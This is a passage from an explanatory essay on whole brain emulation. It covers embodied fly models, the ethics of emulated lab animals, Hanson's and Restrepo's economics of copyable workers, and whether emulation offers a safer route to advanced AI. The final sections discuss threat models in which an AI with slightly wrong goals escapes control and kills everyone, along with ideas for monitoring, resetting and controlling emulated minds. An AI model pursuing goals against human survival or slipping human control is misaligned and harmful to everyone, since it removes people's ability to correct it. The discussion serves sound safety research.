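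Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain and commands to the body. The commands come from a handful of neurons, although more than a thousand descend from a real fly's brain. Two of these neurons steer, one sets the forward speed, and others trigger grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then compute the leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Vision is "decorative" at present and hardly changes what the fly does.

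Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The analogy is fair, but it also shows why a realistic walk is evidence that the controllers learned to walk and little evidence about the brain. The brain model determines when the fly turns, stops, grooms or eats, and Shiu and colleagues had already demonstrated the grooming and feeding circuits without a body. They also tested their model with shuffled wiring, but Eon Systems does not report a comparable test for the embodied fly. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the performance depends on the connectome.

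The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* gives a further reason for caution. It describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of the connections between the fly's nervous system and the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local loops control behaviour together, without a single centre. Eon's trained controllers replace much of this system.

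On the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen at first leaned towards accepting the fly as an emulation and hoped that such models might spare billions of laboratory flies. He became much less confident after reading the company's explanation, and another user agreed that it was not a whole brain emulation. The company says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

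Whether Shiu's model of the fly brain counts as an emulation depends partly on the definition. The model includes about 91% of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons. That passes the original 90% threshold for a "whole brain" model set by Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, but not their later threshold of 95%. The model uses a real wiring diagram and runs at the timescale of spikes, but it gives every neuron the same electrical properties, so it doesn't meet their requirement for diverse cell types. By Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition, it is clearly a simulation rather than an emulation, though a very good one. "Organism simulation", an earlier milestone on the roadmap, describes Eon's fly quite well.

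### Fish and mice

Models of the zebrafish larva have so far covered one behaviour or one region at a time. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish. It correctly predicted how strongly groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. In simZFish, a network of averaged neuron groups controls a body with seven segments and two cameras for eyes. The researchers also put the network into a swimming robot, which held its place in moving water by sight alone.

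ZAPBench, a public benchmark for predicting neural activity, uses recordings from the larva whose wiring researchers are now tracing. The recordings cover two hours and nine conditions. A first model that worked directly from the video did best over short periods and got worse when predicting further ahead. Training it on two other fish as well did not help.

No model of a rodent's brain yet controls a virtual body, according to Schons. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, published a model of 4.2 million rat neurons, less than a tenth of the brain. Its later partner, the EU's Human Brain Project, had roughly €1 billion over a decade, and several of its original goals proved harder than its leaders expected. Both projects had to assume how most neurons connect, because nobody had mapped more than a tiny piece of a rodent's brain.

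On the roadmap's success criteria, the animals stand roughly as follows:

| Animal | Complete scan (1b) | Brain database (2) | Running model (3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Yes, several animals | Wiring, with few electrical measurements | Crawling and steering, below 3 |
| Fruit fly | Yes, several animals | Wiring and predicted transmitters | Feeding and grooming, part of 3 |
| Zebrafish larva | Yes, several animals | Proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Single behaviours, below 3 |
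| Mouse | About a five-hundredth of the brain | No | Pieces of cortex only |

The fly model predicts a lot but does not fully meet criterion 3, because it is inactive until stimulated and so has no basic states such as sleep or wakefulness. No animal's emulation is near criterion 4, the full range of normal behaviour and learning. Criterion 5 would need something like Kaufman's trained worms.

### Test animals that might suffer

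An emulated mouse would be an ideal laboratory animal because researchers could record every neuron, repeat an experiment exactly, and spare living mice. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg argues that the moral status of such animals is uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, roughly that an experiment too painful to do to the biological animal may also be too painful to do to the emulation. In a talk the following year, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he said that we cannot know whether a virtual animal suffers or is just numbers in a computer. He concluded that it is better to be safe than sorry, and called for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals.

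The precaution seems reasonable for an emulation that meets criterion 4. By definition it would do everything the animal does when it is in pain, and scientists infer pain in real mice largely from such behaviour. Few people are certain of the biological theory of consciousness, which implies that this behaviour is no evidence of pain in an emulation because the computer lacks the right hardware. If that theory is wrong, the harm could be large, since a laboratory could run the same painful experiment on thousands of copies.

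In a LessWrong discussion of the ethics of brain emulation, one commenter objected that nobody understands suffering well enough to say which part of it matters morally. Another replied that the standard scientific definition of pain also relies on people knowing what an unpleasant experience is like, and that modern science may have nothing better to offer. That definition may be good enough for people, who can describe their pain, but it is less helpful for flies, living or emulated, because scientists disagree about whether they have experiences at all.

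The analogy also carries over any flaws in the treatment of real animals. Laboratories use enormous numbers of flies with few restrictions, so treating an emulated fly like a living one would restrict very little. Death is also a difficulty, because people can stop, delete or restore emulations from backups, which Sandberg told Live Science "confuses many ethical systems". Restoring a mouse from a copy made before an experiment would undo any injury and learned fear, so killing it might matter much less than killing a living mouse. But the mouse in the experiment would still have felt the pain, even though the restored copy would not remember it.

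The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski also regards emulations as vulnerable, and considers protections for humanlike and animal-like ones separately. This makes sense because an emulated mouse, unlike an emulated person, could not complain or go to court and would depend entirely on the people running it.

The principle of analogy is least useful for emulations that go wrong, as most early ones will. One badly set parameter might leave an emulated mouse with pain pathways that never stop firing, a condition that no living mouse has and no rule for living mice covers. The emulation might also be unable to move or squeal, so the researchers might not notice the problem unless they were monitoring those neurons.

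## The economics of copyable workers

Every work that Sandberg and Bostrom cite on the economic impact of copyable brains is by Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop. The moderator of a talk Hanson gave on the subject called him a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomed the report as a "major milestone" on what he considered the most likely route to artificial intelligence. The roadmap's economic case therefore came from one economist with close ties to the project, and other economists have since disputed several steps in the argument.

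### Copying a lawyer

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) assumes that AI is one of the hardest design problems people will ever face. Computers would then match the brain's power before anyone knew how to program intelligence, and uploads could come first. In a later talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years of experience how far their field had come in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities. That estimate now looks too long, but the argument about wages requires only a machine that can replace a worker and be copied cheaply, so it applies to AI systems too.

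Raising and training a human worker takes two decades or more, but a copy of a trained emulation can start work immediately. The number of workers could therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers to run them.

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

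As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum an uploaded lawyer will accept, further copies of her are worth making, and each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. The wage stops falling near the lowest that any uploaded lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original human lawyers have lost their jobs. Trades in which no upload is trained would follow more slowly, because copies would first have to learn them, though they could borrow money to do so. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

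Hanson's argument needs only a few people willing to be copied, even if most people refuse. Joe Jenkins, writing on a mailing list, doubted that intelligent beings would tolerate thousands of copies of themselves, but added that one willing mind would be enough. Hanson (1998), replying to him, said that his own results did not depend on whether the machines were slaves. By Hanson's reasoning, one willing mind is not quite enough, because a single family of copies could limit its numbers to keep its price up. He requires enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to do this.

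Hanson argued in 1994 that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a government ban on copying would only delay uploads until some country allowed them. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he added that the wealth on offer would create a black market unless enforcement were global and draconian. He expected similar economic results whether cheap emulations were illegal, enslaved, or free but subject to "eviction" for not paying rent.

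He probably underestimates how easy it would be to ban the scanning of human brains, since scanning would take a project too large to hide. A ban on copying would be harder to enforce, because any data centre with enough hardware could run a leaked scan, and the hardware would get cheaper every year.

### A falling wage

A paper that Hanson published in 2001 shows how far wages might fall. If investors can choose between buying a computer now and waiting for prices to drop, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculates that a computer must earn a yearly rent of

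(I + d) × P

where P is its price, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The d is there because a machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Once computers can do a person's work, competition pulls the wage for that work to the same level as the rent.

Suppose the hardware for one emulated lawyer costs $1 million, computer prices halve every two years (Hanson's assumption, which makes d about 0.35), and interest is 5%. The rent is 40% of the price, or $400,000 a year. That is $50 an hour over 8,000 working hours, ignoring electricity and sleep. Human lawyers in this example earn $40 an hour before any copies exist. One uploaded lawyer will agree to be copied only if each copy gets $5 an hour above its running cost, while another will accept $1.

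| Year | Running cost per hour | Wage with only the $5 lawyer | Wage with the $1 lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $40.00 (no copies) | $40.00 (no copies) |
| 1 | $35.36 | $40.00 (no copies) | $36.36 |
| 2 | $25.00 | $30.00 | $26.00 |
| 3 | $17.68 | $22.68 | $18.68 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $17.50 | $13.50 |
| 5 | $8.84 | $13.84 | $9.84 |
| 6 | $6.25 | $11.25 | $7.25 |
| 8 | $3.13 | $8.13 | $4.13 |
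| 10 | $1.56 | $6.56 | $2.56 |

By year 5, a human who needs $10 an hour to live could no longer earn that as a lawyer. The $5 lawyer gets no work once the other is available. Her disadvantage also grows, because hardware makes up less and less of the wage. In year 2 she costs 15% more than her rival, and in year 10 she costs about two and a half times as much. Anyone who lends a copy the price of its hardware has to get most of the money back early, since within two years new copies will be working on machines that cost half as much.

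Nobody is close to year 0. At Epoch AI's estimated chip prices for the end of 2025, the same formula gives about $5,500 an hour for level 4 at its corrected speed. If prices kept falling at the recent rate, level 4 would reach year 0 in about 2037.

Like Hanson's model, the table also assumes that factories can build as many machines as investors want. Replacing 100 million workers with machines at $1 million each would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Wages would therefore stay above the running cost for some time, and the owners of the few available machines would keep the difference. This shortage would delay the fall in wages but not prevent it, because 100 million machines would cost only about $3 trillion by year 10.

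### What an investor could own

If competition drives the wage down to the running cost, nothing is left to repay whoever paid for the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to stay away until researchers had demonstrated the key technologies and could show a plausible path to profit. They also asked what an early developer could own, how securely and for how long, because a firm without good prospects of owning what it developed would be unlikely to start. They left the question open, but they identified an earlier market in realistic virtual animals, which would be in demand as a faster and cheaper way to test biomedical hypotheses.

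Hanson suggested in 1994 that investors could own the emulations' debts, or sell their labour the way companies sell software, charging well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of training the first. Some families of copies might let a central authority decide how many to make, so that no member could undercut the rest.

A small profit on each copy could repay the investment. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If it cost $50 billion, a profit of $1 an hour would bring in $8,000 per copy per year, and a million copies would repay the investment in a little over six years, ignoring interest. The wage could therefore stay close to the table's figures and investors could still recover their money, as long as no rival offered an equally good lawyer for less. Early emulations would have an advantage in experience and reputation, and Hanson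 thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

Theft is a bigger threat to investors, because a thief can put a stolen copy of a worker to work. Hanson imagined millions of illicit copies tortured into working in hidden places, and uploads who feared this enough to live in bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct. An owner would probably keep copies in a few guarded data centres, which would also make them easier for governments to tax and regulate.

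### Who gets copied

The table shows how selection works with two lawyers, and Hanson expected the same process to work on everyone. As wages fell, most uploads would come to be copies of a few capable people with extreme values, who find life worth living even when it is hard and short. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

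Over many rounds of copying, evolution would favour lineages that earned the best long-term return and spent it on more copies, better skills or useful rest. Uploads who were shy about copying, or who made copies simply because they liked having them, would lose their share of the world's wealth. A copy that ran out of money would lose its hardware, and Hanson expected people in the surviving lineages to regard such a death as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Children would be a poor investment, since an adult copy is cheaper and can work at once.

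His 2016 book *The Age of Em* extends this into a description of a whole society. An "em" is an emulated person. Most ems earn near-subsistence wages but need not suffer hunger, sickness or hard physical labour, and they can look forward to a comfortable retirement. Ordinary humans live far from the em cities, mostly on investment income. The era lasts only a year or two by human clocks, but fast ems experience thousands of years in that time.

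Hanson predicts how ems would behave from how people behave today. His colleague Bryan Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, objects that this contradicts the argument about selection. If investors copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, Caplan sees no reason they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. In that case, he argues, most of the book's details are roughly the opposite of what would happen.

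Hanson challenged Caplan to check some pages. Caplan examined five picked by a random number generator and reported in *Hanson's Predictions* that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 63% wrong from Caplan's comments. Half of those errors are errors only if ems have no personality of their own and never disagree with one another.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that submissiveness and working hours have always varied. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by comparison with people today. This reply is reasonable for a moderate amount of docility. But Hanson's theory predicts very strong selection, and in 2008 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that, if docility proved the most productive trait, most robots might be copies of "a few very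 docile human minds". Caplan seems to be right that the theory makes the more detailed predictions in *The Age of Em* doubtful.

Caplan also thinks that most ems would effectively be slaves. His main reason, given in a July 2016 post, is that most people and the law would probably not see them as human. Owners could threaten ems with pain, as Stalin's government threatened its nuclear scientists. Hanson answers that most people in history have not been slaves and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. In *The Future of Slavery*, he also reviewed the research on slavery and still found no reason to think that all ems would be slaves.

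His other reply is that the first scans will destroy the brain, so people will volunteer only if they expect decent treatment, and scanning anyone against their will means killing them. But whoever holds the scan can later treat the copies differently from what the volunteer expected. Hanson had also suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose frozen brains cannot judge what treatment to expect. Whether the copies are enslaved or free affects them far more than it affects the wage, which is much the same because an owner who rents out a slave has to recover the same hardware cost as a lender to a free copy.

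### Groups of copies

Caplan's docile workers serve their employers, but Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, considered copies that serve each other. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

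A group of emulations that accepted deletion could save one of its members at its most alert and productive moment. For each short task, it would start a copy from that saved state, delete the copy when the work was done, and reuse the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next round, and delete the others. Ordinary emulations would object to deletion, so they could not compete on equal terms.

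Suppose fresh copies do twice as much work per hour as ordinary ones. In year 4 of the table, hardware costs $12.50 an hour. Competition between fresh copies would push the price of an ordinary hour's work down towards $6.25, so an ordinary emulation could no longer pay for its hardware.

A superorganism would also solve the investor's problem. Its members could agree to limit copying, so the group could charge more than the running cost without relying on courts to stop piracy.

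Shulman thinks an ordinary mind could be capable of self-sacrifice on this scale. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Some soldiers would die for their country, and might do so many times if another copy took up their life each time. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, because a copy that looked after only itself would neglect the others.

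Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of these gains at less cost. An em could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Ems would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other families of copies. He also expected shared values to be expensive to maintain in large groups, because minds adapt to their tasks and what different copies have learned may be hard to merge. A group that kept returning to one saved state would lose much of this learning.

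Hanson's reply weakens the argument for very large superorganisms more than the argument for small ones. A copy may agree by contract to end at a set time and later change its mind, but Shulman's workers would end after an hour or so, which leaves little time for second thoughts. Hanson himself expected all the workers on some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained em, which would make it easier for them to coordinate. Shulman's paper then turns to war and world government, where such loyalty would matter much more.

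### How fast the economy would grow

The 2001 paper also estimates growth. Hanson starts with a standard equation for the output of an economy, Y:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. Each exponent shows how much output responds to more of that input, and Hanson sets them at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and d is again 0.35. The steady growth rate is then

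(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

which doubles output every 16 years. When computers can replace workers, labour grows with the supply of computers instead of the supply of people. Computers take over labour's exponent, which raises theirs to 0.27, and human population growth drops out:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output now doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker halves every two years, as do computer prices.

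Most of this acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If their prices stopped falling, d would be zero and the second calculation would give 4.3%, the same as the first. If prices halved every five years, it would give about 21%. The result is also sensitive to the exponents, which nobody knows precisely. Raising all of them by a fifth, and adjusting general technology to keep today's growth the same, brings the doubling time below six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 and raising the computers' exponent by the same amount made growth accelerate without limit. He used the simpler version to be conservative.

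Hanson's 2008 article uses history instead. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. He concludes that another jump of this size would make the economy double in "from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months, so his range is too short.

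*The Age of Em* estimates that the economy would double every month, which is within the corrected range. That is eighteen times faster than Hanson's 2001 model predicted, and the estimate depends on a pattern with only two earlier jumps in growth rates. The book also argues from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. But a printer also needs material and electricity, and emulations need advanced chips, which are much harder to make than printer parts.

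Caplan calls the one-month figure Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and shortages of land and natural resources to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson answers that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. The growth jumps that came with farming and industry show that people can overcome such obstacles, but not that they will overcome the next ones within a few years.

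A more general version of the objection is that Hanson's equation lets enough computing power make up for a shortage of anything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in work on AI and economic growth, suggest that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". If land or energy is essential in this sense, a shortage of it will limit what cheap workers can produce, and growth will be slower than either of Hanson's methods implies.

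### Who would gain

Hanson thinks nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Someone who owned the average mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. In 1994 he advised readers to prepare by investing in property and mutual funds, and suggested markets where people could sell part of their future wages.

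Most of the world's people own little besides their ability to work, so this advice would not help them much. Caplan summed up Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who was optimistic about population growth, and the phrase means that humans would have plenty and machines only subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replies that capital would have plenty and labour only subsistence, as Karl Marx predicted.

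Hanson proposed that, if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, and he noted that political systems have often failed to find such deals. Humans would depend on the new economy to respect their property, and Caplan doubts that this would last through the many generations of ems that would pass in one human year.

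Demand for human service might also protect some wages. Rich people may want human waiters and performers, just as they pay for handmade goods. Hanson finds that if jobs that only humans can do kept an exponent of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with total output. Labour's share would first fall to a fifth of its former level, and on his growth figures, wages would take about five and a half years to recover. This holds only if people keep spending a constant share of their rapidly growing income on human service, however good the machines become.

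### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have returned to these questions because of AI. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University analyses an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He cites the roadmap for its estimate of the brain's computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as energy production, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality, which does not.

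In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. An hour of human work is then worth the computing power needed to replace it, which is nearly Hanson's wage rule. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the human contribution does not.

But wages in Restrepo's model do not collapse, because the two models treat the value of computing power differently. Hanson lets investors buy as much computing power as they find profitable, and each extra computer adds less output than the one before. Restrepo takes the supply of computing power as given and assumes that output depends only on computing and human skill, and that doubling both doubles output. In the long run, an extra unit of computing is therefore worth a fixed amount, and so is the human work that can substitute for it.

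He also argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as before, because a representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, if they could earn more there than outside, they would already be doing so. Individual workers could still lose badly, because the result concerns total wages.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument works only if nothing else is scarce, since a zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but people without land would miss part of the gain. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already use computers, and going from partial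 to full automation might leave them worse off. They expect some demand for human work to persist, for example in sport, where people pay partly to see human struggle.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. They show that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Those data are old, and Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023 suggests that the slowdown has not affected the hardware that matters most here.

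Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated, under a headline saying that most jobs are not important enough to automate. His paper only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. In his model, people keep this work because they already do it for less than the computing power would cost, so it would not be well paid.

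How wages adjust, like how emulation itself arrives, depends on which requirement is met last. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and knowledge is the last requirement, a worker's wage drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with that worker's skill could do. An emulation that could learn any job would threaten many trades at once, so the drop in wages would be unusually widespread if researchers worked out the biology after computers had become cheap.

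## Whether emulation would be a safer path to advanced AI

The 2008 roadmap discusses artificial intelligence only briefly. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that anyone who understood the brain at a high level could probably use that understanding to build AI. Human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains, though it might also speed up neuroscience enough to make emulation possible for other purposes. If emulation researchers found an efficient way to simulate the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules, programmers could use the result as a general learning system. In their introduction, Sandberg and Bostrom list this kind of borrowing, called neuromorphic engineering, among the benefits of the work.

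Soon afterwards, people who worried about advanced AI began to ask whether emulation might be the safer way to get it. They feared that nobody could stop a machine much more capable than people if its designers had got its goals slightly wrong. A copied human brain would at least start out with human goals. The argument has four premises:

- An emulation would keep the motives of the person scanned.
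- Researchers could copy emulations and run them fast, and the copies could work out how to build other AI safely.
- Emulation could arrive before other kinds of advanced AI.
- Work on emulation would not bring forward something more dangerous.

Anna Salamon developed the argument with Carl Shulman, her colleague at the Singularity Institute. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all kinds of mental work.

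The institute's next assessment, from a two-day workshop after its 2011 conference, was less favourable. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the workshop report. An online discussion of it, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, quotes the group's best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech". The group reached this view because it thought that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, and that less time to prepare would lower the chance of a good outcome.

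### Human motives

The case for trusting an emulation starts from the difficulty of designing a mind from scratch. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argues that a more intelligent agent can rearrange the world more thoroughly to suit its goals, and that most large rearrangements would kill everyone. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and machines could have a much wider range of them, so it would be very difficult to build a powerful AI that wants to keep people around. Emulations are better understood because they begin with human values. Salamon acknowledged that this has downsides too, illustrating them with a picture of marching soldiers.

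A reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise several objections that Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People know roughly how humans behave but much less about how a modified emulation would, whereas programmers can try to design an AI they understand. Humans are often not very nice, so a human mind may be a poor template for a superintelligence. Copying someone's values may also take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to work.

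Probably the most serious of these problems is that an emulation could do its job before it was trustworthy, and employers would then have little reason to keep improving it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that the technology would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

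*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a biological reason to expect distortion. An emulation needs rules for how neurons respond to signals from one millisecond to the next, which biologists understand fairly well, and for how synapses change over hours and days, which they understand badly. Most existing models leave out the slow changes. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. To learn the slow rules directly, researchers would have to observe the same synapses in a living brain for days, but every method with fine enough resolution destroys the tissue.

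Small chemical differences can noticeably affect a mind. Benzodiazepines impair memory, SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects people's style of thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisably the original person but have different moods and learn differently. At worst, according to the memo, an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

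Drugs are imperfect evidence that errors in an emulation could spoil its motives. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain as trustworthy as before, so an error with a similar effect need not do so. But the makers of an emulation would not know in advance how large their errors were, and a wrong rule in the model might push the emulated brain into states that no living brain can reach.

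Tests could catch some of these errors. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, a recent forum post, points out that ordinary researchers could check an emulated mouse with a battery of tests, but that no one can do the same for the goals of a superhuman AI. This is an advantage, though the tests would mainly show that the mouse behaves like a mouse. No animal experiment can show whether an emulated person would stay honest after a subjective year among copies of themselves.

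### Who controls the copies

A faithful copy might not stay faithful if its owner could edit it. Salamon thinks the brain is too tangled to improve by deliberate redesign, but evolution improved it by trying variations, and experimenters could do the same with emulations. They could vary an emulation's biology or education and copy whichever version worked. An owner could also save an emulation at a convenient moment and restart it from there whenever its attitude changed. Salamon remarked that Big Brother could use this to keep people's goals fixed.

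Salamon also presented this ability as an advantage. If operators could start one person many times from the same state, they could learn how that person behaves under different pressures, then put copies into narrow roles within an institution more predictable than any individual in it. She illustrated the idea with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and accepted that moral objections might rule it out.

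A laboratory that wanted reliable safety researchers would need much the same equipment as a government that wanted obedient soldiers, so the benefit seems hard to get without the danger. Once operators can test, restrict and reset an emulation, the character of whoever holds the scan matters more than that of the person scanned.

Competition could change emulations even without a tyrant. Salamon cites an earlier essay by Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*, about a world in which engineers can separate the skills for a job from the rest of the mind. Minds that kept only the skills might then outcompete minds that kept the rest as well. Shulman thought the self-sacrificing groups of copies he expected to evolve could increase the risk that human values would be overridden, but that their discipline might also help solve global coordination problems. A commenter on the recent forum post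 adds that emulations who enhanced themselves would be far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

Owners could also misuse other kinds of AI, so these worries do not show that emulations would be worse. But starting with a human mind solves only part of the problem, because someone would still have to protect that mind from its owners and competitors. Salamon hoped that people could set up the necessary institutions in advance, because they already know a good deal about human psychology.

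### Time to think

Salamon argues that fast emulations could give their developers more time to work on safety. In her example, one side in an arms race is four years ahead, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that side develops emulation first and can run its emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures before the other side catches up.

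Fast emulations would also have more time to think about each computer they used. Salamon repeated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Better computers let programmers build powerful systems by brute force, with less understanding of how they work. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so to them the computers would stop getting faster. Salamon expected this to favour deep understanding over brute force, and to make it easier for emulations to watch the AI programs they experimented with.

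The 2026 memo makes such large speed-ups look unlikely. In its main example, about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs) run one emulation together, updating every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. All of them must finish a step before any can begin the next. An emulation running N times faster than a person has 100 ÷ N microseconds for each step, and the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds.

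| Speed compared with a person | Time available per step | Subjective length of a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 4 years |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 20 years |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 40 years |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 4,000 years |

On these figures, the arithmetic alone limits the emulation to about nine times human speed, and communication between the chips lowers the practical limit to about five. Using more GPUs would shorten the arithmetic, but a single message across the network would still take around a microsecond. A coarser model, updated once a millisecond like the roadmap's level 4, would allow ten times as long for each step. At a thousand times human speed, though, each step would last only a microsecond, and a single message would leave no time for computing. Special-purpose chips might raise the limit, but it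 is safer to assume a lead of twenty subjective years than one of four thousand.

Cost is a further obstacle. The memo estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, mainly to hold three to five petabytes of data about its synapses. (Three petabytes would fill 37,500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so the lower figures seem to assume some compression.) At 20,000 GPUs and $2 per GPU per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. If it ran five times faster than a person, each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000, about forty times the cost of a senior professional. The same GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of emulations, but also of other AI.

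Some researchers would settle for an emulation that behaves like a particular person for only a short time. They could restart it for each small task, and many copies could check and combine one another's work. In the comments on the recent post, its author guesses that an emulation lasting two or thirty minutes would be too limited to do much about the dangers of AI. Five or ten hours might be about enough, and a month probably would be. These are only guesses, but a frozen emulation that lasts seconds or minutes falls well short of them. Even this limited plan therefore needs the slow learning rules that biologists don't have.

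Faster thinking would also help the people building dangerous AI. One participant in the discussion of the 2011 report argued that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so extra time for everyone would not help unless the safety researchers had most of the emulations. Another replied that a group which dominated emulation would have no strong reason to hurry to build more powerful AI, since it would already have most of what such AI could give it. The first answered that "natural stupidity" could still be a reason.

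### Why earlier might be safer

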